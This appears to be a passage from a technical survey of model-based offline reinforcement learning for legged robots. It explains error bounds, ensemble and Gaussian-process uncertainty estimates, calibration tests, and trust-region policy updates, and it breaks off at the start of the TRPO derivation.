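# Trust regions and uncertainty constraints in model-based offline reinforcement learning and learning-based control

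## Learning a controller from recorded data, and why model errors matter

Model-based offline reinforcement learning builds a controller from recordings of a system in use. It fits a predictive model to the recordings, then trains the controller using that model, without trials on the real system. Learning-based control, a related branch of control engineering, also fits models to data but puts more emphasis on planning and proofs of safety. Both are attractive where trials are slow, costly or dangerous, as with legged robots, cars and medical treatment.

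Model-based offline reinforcement learning and learning-based control share a weakness: a fitted model is accurate near the recorded situations but may be badly wrong away from them. A controller sometimes scores well in the model by going where the model is wrong, and much of the work in both fields aims to prevent this. A trust region limits how far each update may move the controller, while an uncertainty constraint penalises or forbids situations in which the model's predictions are doubtful. Both matter more when a small prediction error quickly turns into a large error in expected performance, which in the worst case happens very fast.

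### A walking robot and its log

ANYmal D is a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, trained walking controllers for it from recorded data. Their set-up illustrates the basic terms.

The *state* $s$ describes the robot at one instant. Here it is 45 numbers: the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the position, velocity and torque of each of the 12 joints. The *action* $a$ is a set of 12 target joint positions, which the controller sends 50 times a second. The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the controller, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *dynamics* $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$, given the current state and action. The theory usually assumes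 that the state is complete. These 45 numbers omit some information, such as the ground ahead, so Li and colleagues give their model the last 32 steps instead of one.

Each step earns a *reward* $r(s,a)$. For ANYmal D the reward rises as the robot matches the commanded speed and turning rate, and falls with tilting, unwanted contacts, jerky commands and large torques. The *return* of a policy is its expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

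$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues set it to 0.99, so each reward counts 1% less than the one a step earlier. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the return behaves roughly like a total over 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 100. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the policy $\pi$ would collect from state $s$ onwards.

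In *offline* reinforcement learning, the algorithm has a fixed set of recorded transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ and no further contact with the system. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which introduced one of the early algorithms for training against a learned model, uses this definition. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the recordings.

Such logs tend to be narrow, partly because people try not to damage their robots. Li and colleagues collected about an hour of real walking, some 200,000 transitions, using software that drew random speed commands and rejected any that would have taken the robot past a safety boundary. A smaller simulated log accompanies the system's public code, and Singh (2026) examined it row by row in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. It holds 200 seconds of movement, all in one trotting gait, with about twenty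 different speed commands. The robot never falls, and a thigh touches the ground in one row out of 10,000, so a model fitted to this log has no example of what follows a stumble.

### Two routes from a model to a controller

A *dynamics model* $\hat T$ is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Feeding each prediction back in as the next state, with actions chosen by some policy, produces a *rollout*, a simulated sequence of states and actions, but it also feeds back each prediction's error. Singh retrained the ANYmal D model on the small public log and simulated two seconds of walking, during which the real robot covered 1.5 m. The predicted final position was off by 0.51 m to 0.84 m, depending on the training method, whereas assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave an error of 0.45 m. Singh had about a thousandth of the data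 that Li's group reports for its own model, so these figures are better evidence about small logs than about the method at full scale.

One way to use the model is to train a policy inside it. At each update, Li and colleagues start 4,096 simulated robots from recorded states, run each for 100 steps under the current policy, and adjust the policy to increase the total reward. Each update uses about 2.3 hours of simulated walking, more than twice as long as the real recording. After up to 2,500 updates, the policy runs on the robot without the model.

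The other route keeps the model in use while the machine runs. In *model predictive control* (MPC), a planner searches for a short sequence of actions that scores well in the model, executes only the first action, measures the resulting state and plans again. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) does this with a model pretrained on offline data from a real robot, then fine-tunes the model on data gathered by planning with it, so the method is not strictly offline. Planning takes more computation at run time, but each plan starts from a measured state, so prediction errors accumulate only over the length of one plan. Measuring the state doesn't correct the model, however, so unless the model is refit, the planner will use the same wrong prediction whenever the machine returns to the same state.

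### Model exploitation

Both routes search for whatever scores highest in the model, and the search itself introduces an error. Suppose that 100 candidate policies each have a true return of 50, and that the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The estimate for any one policy chosen in advance is right on average, but the highest of the 100 estimates will average about 75. With 10,000 candidates, it will average close to 89. The search selects the policy whose return the model overestimates most. This is an example of *model exploitation*, in which a policy or planner scores well in the model by using the model's errors. Training a neural network policy amounts to a much longer search than one over 10,000 candidates, and the errors in a real model are neither independent nor evenly spread. They are largest away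 from the data, so the search can find large overestimates by moving in that direction.

Li and colleagues' method subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. They deliberately trained one policy with the penalty at a fifth of its usual weight. That policy earned high rewards in the model, but on the real robot it produced an unstable gait and frequent collisions.

Exploitation also occurs in *online* reinforcement learning, where the robot keeps collecting data during training, but there it tends to correct itself. A policy that relies on a wrong prediction soon leads the robot into the situation where that prediction fails. The robot stumbles, and the next version of the model learns from the new data to predict the stumble. Offline training lacks this correction, which Yu and colleagues give as the reason for special care in the offline setting. Li and colleagues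 add that the missing transitions are typically the failures and recoveries that an online learner would encounter without trying. Without them, the wrong prediction remains throughout training, and every update can push the policy further towards it.

### Measuring a one-step error

Putting a number on the damage requires a measure of how far a predicted distribution over next states lies from the true one. The *total variation distance* between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

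$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. If the true probability that a foot slips is 0.10 and the model predicts 0.11, the distance is 0.01.

The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is an average of log ratios,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

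and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. For the same foot it comes to about 0.0005. It has no upper limit, and the order of the arguments matters. If a model gives the slip no chance at all, the total variation distance from the truth is 0.10, while the KL divergence is infinite with the true distribution first and 0.105 with the model first. Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, connects the two measures. A designer can therefore limit the KL divergence, which is easy to compute for the Gaussian distributions that most neural policies and models output, and obtain a limit on total variation as well.

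### From one-step error to error in return

The *telescoping lemma* gives the exact relation between one-step errors and the error in the return. Yu and colleagues adapted it from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the policy's return in the real system, $\hat\eta(\pi)$ its return in the model, and $V^\pi$ its value function in the real system. Define the one-step error in units of value:

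$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')].$$

$G$ is the amount by which the model flatters action $a$ in state $s$, if everything after that one step were real.

Now imagine a run in which the policy acts in the model for the first $j$ steps and in the real system from then on, and let $W_j$ be its expected return. With $j = 0$ the whole run is real, so $W_0 = \eta(\pi)$. As $j$ grows without limit the whole run takes place in the model, so $W_\infty = \hat\eta(\pi)$. The runs behind $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ are alike up to the state and action at step $j$. They differ in whether the model or the real system supplies the next state, and after that both continue in the real system and collect $V^\pi(s')$. With the discount for that step,

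$$W_{j+1} - W_j = \gamma^{\,j+1}\, \mathbb{E}[G(s_j,a_j)],$$

where $s_j$ and $a_j$ come from a rollout in the model. Adding these differences from $j = 0$ upwards cancels every term except the first and the last:

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,j+1}\, \mathbb{E}[G(s_j,a_j)].$$

Nothing in this is an approximation. A bound follows in two short steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and changing a distribution by a total variation distance $\varepsilon$ can shift the average value by at most $\varepsilon$ times that range. So $|G| \le \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The weights $\gamma^{\,j+1}$ add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Together,

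$$|\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With a discount of 0.99 and a seemingly accurate model whose one-step error is 0.01 everywhere, the one-step error in value is at most $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. The weights on these errors add up to 99, so the predicted return may be wrong by up to 99 out of a possible 100.

The figure of 99 is what this bound permits, and no real system reaches it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual derivation of this result, known in its general form as the simulation lemma, overestimates how probability errors accumulate. It allows a fresh 1% of the probability to go astray at every step, as if the share that had already gone astray could do so again. Their replacement, for a model with the correct reward function, is

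$$|\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which comes to 49.75 in the example. A system with two states attains it exactly. Give a robot a reward of 1 for each step on its feet and 0 for ever after a fall, and let it fall with probability 0.01 at each step. Its true return is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99) = 50.25$. A model fitted to a log without falls predicts that it stays up, and puts the return at 100. (Lobel and Parr's own example is the mirror image, with the fall in the model.) The lemma confirms the sum: each step flatters the policy by $0.01 \times 50.25 = 0.5025$, and 99 times that is 49.75. So a robot that falls over after two seconds on average gets a perfect score from a model that is 99% right at every step.

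The discount makes a great deal of difference, as the same one-step error of 0.01 shows at other settings.

| Discount | Highest possible return | Classical bound on the error | Tight bound (Lobel and Parr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a discount of 0.999, the classical bound is ten times the largest possible return, so it is uninformative. The two bounds nearly coincide for small errors. At a discount of 0.99, both require a one-step error of roughly 1 in 2,000 to guarantee a return within 5 points out of 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the view that such bounds are structurally tight and that progress has to come from training the model better. That is a fair reading for errors small enough to give a useful guarantee.

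Definitions of total variation differ by a factor of two across papers, so comparing such formulas requires checking which definition each one uses. Some authors take the largest difference in probability over events, as above. Others use a quantity twice as large, either the largest difference in the average of any function with values between −1 and 1 or, for discrete outcomes, the sum of absolute differences in probability. Lobel and Parr use the sum and halve it in their formulas. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues set the event and function definitions equal, though the second is twice the first. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) prints the lemma with an additional factor of two in front, which would give 198 out of 100 for the same example under the event definition.

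Total variation has another drawback for robots. If the real system and the model are both deterministic and their predictions differ even slightly, the two distributions have no outcome in common and the distance is 1. Yu and colleagues offer an alternative for this case. If the value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, then $|G|$ is at most $L$ times the distance between the predicted and the true next state. They concede that this assumption is generally impossible to verify. It looks especially doubtful for a walking robot about to trip, because a few millimetres of foot height can determine whether it falls.

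### The states over which the error counts

The lemma averages the one-step error over the states that the *new* policy visits in the model. With recorded data, we can only measure the error on states that the behaviour policy visited, and a model can do well there while the sum in the lemma is large. Singh's audit may contain an example. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the publicly released ANYmal D model on fresh data from a physics simulator, and all 18 then predicted that simulator better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Policies trained in the original model could walk, but 13 of the 18 fine-tuned copies produced policies that failed. The test used a hand-built simulator and no hardware, so it does not show how often this happens on real robots, but it suggests that accuracy on recorded data is not enough.

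The original version of the lemma, from Luo, Xu and colleagues, reverses the roles of the model and the real system. It averages over states that the new policy visits in the real system and uses the model's value function. Estimating that average would take new trials for every candidate policy, so they keep each new policy close, in KL divergence, to one whose real trajectories they already have. The lemma then leads directly to a trust region. The version in *MOPO* leads to an uncertainty penalty instead, because it needs only rollouts in the model and an estimate of the model's error at each state they pass through.

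### Policy-induced shift and environment change

So far, the policy is the only reason the states that matter differ from the states in the log. The new policy visits different states and takes different actions than the behaviour policy did, which is called *policy-induced shift*. Suppose the log contains only trotting at moderate speed, and a policy trained in the model learns a fast, tightly banked turn. The robot, the floor and the laws of motion have not changed since the recording, but the model is wrong about the turn because the log contains no turns like it.

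*Environment change* is another kind of mismatch. Suppose somebody straps a heavy battery to the robot's back after the recording, and the robot keeps trotting as before. Its states and joint commands may stay well inside the range of the log, but the same command in the same state now leads to a different next state. No amount of data recorded without the battery would help.

A formula from Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, makes the difference precise. They compare the probability of a whole trajectory in the training data with its probability when the new policy runs in the real system, and split the ratio into two products over time steps. One product compares the model's dynamics $q$ with the real dynamics $p$, and the other compares the policy that generated the data with the new one. Both take it for granted that there is a single $p$, which held during recording and still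 holds. If the system has since changed from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$, the part that concerns the dynamics becomes

$$\frac{q}{p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{q}{p_{\text{old}}} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{new}}},$$

and a log recorded under $p_{\text{old}}$ contains no information about the last factor.

Trust regions and uncertainty constraints were designed for policy-induced shift. The error estimate in *MOPO* has to be at least as large as the distance between the model and the dynamics that produced the data, and Li and colleagues describe their problem as policies leaving the range of the dataset. When the robot carries the extra battery, such an estimate can stay low even though the predictions are wrong. Models trained on the same old log will tend to agree about a trotting robot, but all of them will leave out the added weight. A guarantee based on their agreement then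 no longer holds, and nothing in the models' output shows that it has failed.

The gap between a simulator and a physical robot has the same form, since the same command has different results in each. Li and colleagues trained one ANYmal D policy on a million simulated transitions and another on 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real ones. On the real robot, the first scored 0.82 on a normalised scale and the second scored 0.91. The score fell with larger shares of real data, to 0.59 when 60% of the transitions were real. Li and colleagues attributed this drop to the lack of falls and other risky behaviour in the real recordings, which came from the right dynamics but covered too little of what the robot might do.

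## Fitting the dynamics model and measuring what it does not know

An uncertainty penalty needs an estimate of the model's error in situations that the data doesn't cover. A model that outputs a single predicted state doesn't provide one, so most methods fit a model that outputs a probability distribution. The distribution can be wide for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, such as gravel shifting under a foot, and more data would not reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more is collected. Model exploitation arises mainly from epistemic uncertainty, because a policy can allow for shifting gravel that the model describes correctly, but not for a stumble that is missing from the data.

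### Fitting an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a set of neural networks trained separately on the same data. Each network $i$ takes a state and an action and outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every coordinate of the next state, and usually for the reward too. In the common recipe, which Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the network treats the coordinates as independent once it has the state and action. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded next states. For one coordinate with recorded value $y$, that means minimising the average of

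$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(y-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i^2\right].$$

The first term is large when the network predicts a small $\sigma_i$ but its error is large. The second term grows with $\sigma_i$, so predicting a large $\sigma_i$ everywhere also raises the loss. If the squared error in some region averages $m$, the loss is lowest at $\sigma_i^2 = m$. Training therefore moves the predicted variance in each region toward the network's mean squared error on the training data there.

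A small change to the loss removes this property. The public code for the ANYmal D model draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and minimises its squared distance from $y$. On average, that squared distance is $(\mu_i-y)^2+\sigma_i^2$, which is lowest at $\sigma_i=0$ however noisy the system is. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found that the released model's predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than its actual one-step error. Li and colleagues had taken the low value as a sign that the environment has little randomness. Their penalty doesn't use $\sigma_i$, but a method that did would estimate almost no uncertainty anywhere.

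The networks also have to differ from one another, so they start from different random weights and process the data in different orders. Many implementations also train each network on its own resample of the log, drawn with replacement, which contains about 63% of the distinct transitions. Where data are dense, all the networks fit roughly the same values. Where data are sparse, their predictions depend more on initialisation and resampling and tend to diverge, though training does not guarantee this.

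Researchers choose the ensemble size mostly by habit. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) traces the usual practice to an earlier online algorithm that, with no stated reason, trained seven networks and kept the five with the best validation accuracy. *MOPO* generates its rollouts with five and computes its penalty from all seven. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a pool of 100 and samples a smaller active ensemble from it.

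### Reading uncertainty from the ensemble

The most direct epistemic measure is *disagreement*, the spread of the means around their average $\bar\mu$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\mu_i(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\|^2.$$

MOReL, an algorithm from the same year as *MOPO*, uses the largest distance between any two means instead. *MOPO* ignores the means and takes the largest predicted variance, $\max_i \|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|$, where $\Sigma_i$ is network $i$'s covariance matrix. On its face that is an aleatoric measure. The *combined variance* treats the ensemble as one mixture of Gaussians and includes both kinds of uncertainty. For a single coordinate it is

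$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2\right) - \bar\mu^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

An invented example with five networks shows how much the measures can differ. On gravel, which the data cover well, all five networks predict a forward speed of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a turn that is missing from the data, they predict 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

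| Measure | Recorded gravel | Unrecorded turn |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (variance of the means) | 0 | 0.32 |
| Largest difference between two means | 0 | 1.6 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Combined variance | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A penalty on the largest predicted variance would push the policy off the gravel and into the turn. The penalty still works fairly well on the usual benchmarks, probably because their simulators are deterministic. Benechehab and colleagues point out that with no randomness to fit, $\sigma_i$ can only reflect the network's own errors. This may also be why *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the largest predicted standard deviation and describes it as epistemic. That description would be wrong for a real robot with noisy sensors on loose ground.

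### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. It gives a mean and a variance at every input, and both come from a formula instead of a comparison between networks. The user chooses a *kernel* $k(z,z')$, which sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated before any data arrive. Here an input $z$ is a state and action together, and each coordinate of the next state usually gets its own process. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

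$$k(z,z') = \lambda \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the prior variance and the length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Suppose that the log holds $N$ inputs with measured outputs $\mathbf{y}$ and noise variance $\sigma_w^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between recorded inputs, and $\mathbf{k}_*$ the vector of kernel values between them and a new input $z_*$. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction at $z_*$, as Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, derive it, has mean and variance

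$$\mu(z_*) = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad v(z_*) = k(z_*,z_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The variance $v$ is epistemic. Adding $\sigma_w^2$ gives the variance of a new noisy measurement.

With $\lambda = \ell = 1$, a noise variance of 0.01 and a single observation of value 1, the mean at distance $d$ from the observation is $e^{-d^2/2}/1.01$ and the variance is $1 - e^{-d^2}/1.01$.

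| Distance from the observation | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

Three length-scales away, the observation has almost no influence, and the prediction has returned to the prior. An ensemble's predictions are not guaranteed to do this. How far from the observation this happens depends on the length-scale. At distance 1, the variance would be 0.23 with a length-scale of 2, and 0.98 with a length-scale of 0.5. The usual remedy is to choose $\lambda$, $\ell$ and $\sigma_w^2$ by maximising the probability of the recorded outputs, but Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this search can end in a poor local optimum.

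The formula for $v$ does not include the measured outputs $\mathbf{y}$, so once the kernel is fixed, a surprising measurement lowers the variance exactly as much as an expected one. If the environment changed, measurements from before the change would still keep the variance low at the inputs they cover. With further assumptions about the true function, a multiple of the standard deviation bounds the model's error, and some safety proofs rely on such bounds.

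### Choosing between the two

The size of the dataset often decides the choice between a Gaussian process and a neural network. Fitting an exact Gaussian process to $N$ data points requires solving a linear system with an $N \times N$ matrix. For the 200,000 transitions that Li and colleagues recorded on ANYmal D, this matrix has 40 billion entries and takes up 320 gigabytes in double precision. Approximations need less memory and computation but lose some accuracy in the mean or the variance. A neural network can train on the same data in small batches.

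High dimension causes a different difficulty, because almost every new input can look equally unknown. If a new input for ANYmal D differs from its nearest recorded neighbour by half a length-scale in each of the 57 state and action coordinates, the total distance is 3.8 length-scales and the variance is back at its prior value. Giving each coordinate its own length-scale helps if many coordinates matter little. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that Gaussian processes rarely scale to high dimensions and that ensembles, the alternative, tend to underestimate their uncertainty.

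The squared-exponential kernel models contact poorly because it assumes a very smooth function. When a foot hits the ground, its velocity can jump between two nearly identical states. Suppose that two inputs lie 0.1 apart on either side of an impact, with measured values of 1 and −1. With the kernel from the example above, the Gaussian process predicts 0.33 and −0.33 at those points, with a standard deviation of 0.08. It has smoothed away two-thirds of the jump, and its error is about eight times its stated uncertainty, even at the recorded points. A shorter length-scale would fit the jump but raise the variance between recorded points in all the smooth regions. A neural network can be steep in one place and smooth elsewhere, and networks that put the impact in slightly different places will disagree there, which correctly indicates uncertainty about where the jump occurs.

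A Gaussian process suits a smooth system with few coordinates and a few hundred or a few thousand measurements. For example, it can model the part of a robot arm's motion that a physics model predicts incorrectly. Scampicchio and colleagues report that Gaussian processes achieve excellent accuracy with little data and little tuning. For a legged robot with a long data log, an ensemble is the practical choice, but its uncertainty estimates need checking.

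### Calibration and how to test it

A model is *calibrated* if outcomes it gives probability $p$ happen a fraction $p$ of the time. For a Gaussian prediction, 68% of the true values should fall within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two. A fuller test computes, for each held-out value, the fraction of the predicted distribution that lies below it. In a calibrated model, these fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The model overstates its uncertainty if they cluster around 0.5 and understates it if they cluster near 0 and 1.

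Calibration is separate from *ranking*, which only requires that larger uncertainty goes with larger error. The usual score is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the measure orders the predictions exactly by their true errors and about 0 when there is no relation. A measure that is ten times too small everywhere can still rank perfectly, and a penalty's weight can correct for a constant factor.

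Either test should use whole trajectories that the model has never seen. A random split of transitions makes the test much too easy. At 50 steps a second, neighbouring rows are 20 milliseconds apart and nearly identical. If a random tenth of the rows is held out, 99% of the test rows have an immediate neighbour in the training set, so the test mostly measures how well the model interpolates across 20 milliseconds. The problem is worse for models that take a history as input. The public ANYmal D code cuts its log into overlapping windows of 40 rows, and a random split of those windows would put nearly every test row into the training set as well. The log doesn't mark episode boundaries, so Singh had to recover them from the rows in which all joint velocities and actions are zero.

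The test starts the model from a recorded state, feeds it the recorded actions and compares its predictions with the recording at several horizons. The sample size is the number of separate trajectories, because errors within one trajectory are strongly correlated. Singh's 10,000 rows yield only 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps.

On those 20 trajectories, disagreement in the released ANYmal D model ranked errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but it was much too small. Only 16% of one-step errors fell within one standard deviation, and only 4.6% did over 100 steps. No record exists of which rows trained that model, so its training data may include some of the test data. But disagreement was also too small at one step in models that Singh trained with two episodes held out at a time.

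Singh traces part of the shortfall to the architecture. The five networks share a large trunk that holds 89% of each network's parameters, so they can differ only in how they map the trunk's output to a prediction. When each network simulated its own trajectory, using fully separate networks trained on the small log raised coverage over 100 steps from 42% to 48%. The released code instead feeds all five networks the same averaged prediction at each step, so the spread at step 100 reflects their disagreement about that single step, not the accumulated error. Letting each network of the released model continue from its own predictions raised coverage from 4.6% to 33%.

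Rescaling the predicted standard deviation partly corrects it. The method finds the multiplier that makes 68% of held-out errors fall within one standard deviation, then applies it to new predictions. For the released model, this factor was 6.6 at one step and 31 over 100 steps, so a single factor could not fit both horizons. With a separate factor for each horizon, fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, coverage within one standard deviation was correct. Over 100 steps, however, only 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. Results were mixed for models tested on episodes they had not seen. *UNIQ* (2026) applies a related correction to estimates of a policy's value because the scale of an ensemble's spread differs between tasks.

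Ensembles can also overestimate their error. Benechehab and colleagues tested one on held-out data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that the fractions clustered around 0.5. They used the combined variance, and suggest that each network's own $\sigma_i$ already matched its error, so adding the disagreement between networks counted some of the error twice. Singh measured only the disagreement. Calibration depends on the uncertainty measure, the loss and the data, so "ensemble uncertainty" is too vague a term for a general verdict.

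### The 2021 comparison of penalties

Held-out trajectories still come from the behaviour policy, so they don't show whether a penalty works in the states the new policy visits. Lu and colleagues designed two tests for this, using D4RL, a public benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. In the first, they trained ensembles on data from one policy and tested them on data that other policies had collected with the same robot. In the second, they trained policies in the model without a penalty and picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They ran these policies in the model, then loaded each state and action from these runs into the robot simulator to get the true next state, which let them measure uncertainty where policies exploit the model.

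They compared six measures, including two that are new here: the variance of the log-likelihoods that the networks assign to a sampled next state, and the KL divergence between one network's prediction and that of the rest. The table gives the measures' Spearman correlations with the true squared error for Hopper and for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | Hopper, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
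|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Combined variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Largest difference between means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The combined standard deviation tracked the true error best, though by a small margin over the measures in *MOPO* and MOReL. Combined measures also stay fairly stable as the ensemble grows, whereas measures that take a maximum tend to increase, so a penalty weight tuned for a smaller ensemble no longer suits a larger one. When Lu and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the measure for 12 datasets, it picked a combined measure for nine and the largest predicted variance for three. The drop on HalfCheetah, from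 0.82 to 0.61, shows that even the best measure tracks the error much less closely when a policy has been exploiting the model.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well each uncertainty measure detects large prediction errors and inputs far from the logged data. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen extreme case above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing. The combined standard deviation scored 0.90 at detecting the largest tenth of prediction errors but 0.79 at detecting the tenth of inputs farthest from the data. Ensembles can therefore give low uncertainty far from the data. One known cause is that a network may map distant inputs to nearly the same internal representation as familiar ones, so every member handles them as if they were familiar. Lu and colleagues also see a benefit in this, because some of those far predictions are accurate and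 a policy can learn from them. Their results support this in two deterministic simulators, but relying on such predictions is riskier on a machine that could fall if a confident prediction is wrong.

### Measuring distance to the data

An estimator can avoid the problem by measuring distance directly. For each simulated transition, SUMO, from Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, searches the log for the nearest recorded one and sets

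$$u = \log\big(\|(s,a,\hat s') - (s,a,s')_{\text{nearest}}\| + 1\big),$$

where $\hat s'$ is the predicted next state. The formula comes from a standard way of estimating a probability density from the distance to the nearest sample. On 15 D4RL datasets, with simulated transitions from unpenalised policies, its Spearman correlation with the true error averaged 0.83. MOReL's measure averaged 0.71 and *MOPO*'s 0.70. Used as the penalty in *MOPO*, it raised the average benchmark score from 59.7 to 69.3. Qiao and colleagues did not test the combined standard deviation, which had done best in 2021, so whether SUMO beats the strongest ensemble measure is still open. The search also becomes expensive as the log and the number of coordinates grow.

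The choice of distance matters too. Leaving the predicted next state out of the search cut SUMO's correlation from 0.83 to 0.63 on six of the datasets. Euclidean distance also combines radians, metres per second and newton-metres as if they were the same unit, so the result depends on how the user scales the coordinates. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a metric in which two inputs are far apart if the predicted next state changes a lot along the shortest path between them. Suh and colleagues keep the Euclidean distance but smooth it so that a planner can use its gradient to move back toward the data. If the model's error changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then the error at a new input is at most the error at the nearest recorded input plus $L$ times the distance to it. Ensemble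 disagreement has no comparable guarantee, though $L$ itself has to be estimated.

Disagreement and distance can both stay low after an environment change, as with the extra battery, and disagreement can stay low even when the change shows in the model's inputs. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict how a simulated pusher moves a block, using features from camera images. Disagreement ranked the true position errors moderately well one step ahead (correlation 0.56), but barely better than chance over long rollouts. When they made the floor slippery, the position error rose to 2.8 times its normal level while disagreement fell by about a quarter. The networks' inputs included recent frames in which the block slid too far, but their predictions did not use the block's response to earlier pushes. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble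 would not help, because all its members would fail to use the same evidence.

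## Limiting how far the policy moves: trust regions

Uncertainty estimates can be low where a model is badly wrong, so many methods keep the policy close to one that has already produced data, which requires no such estimate. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) showed why this should help. They trained a model on data from one policy, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and tested the model on each later policy. The model's error rose with the KL divergence between the later policy and the first, which a trust region limits. The error rose more slowly when the model had more training data.

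### The trust-region update

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced the standard method, TRPO, in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. It needs no dynamics model. It starts from the *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a)$, the extra return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. Advantages under the old policy $\pi$ give the return of a new policy $\pi'$ exactly:

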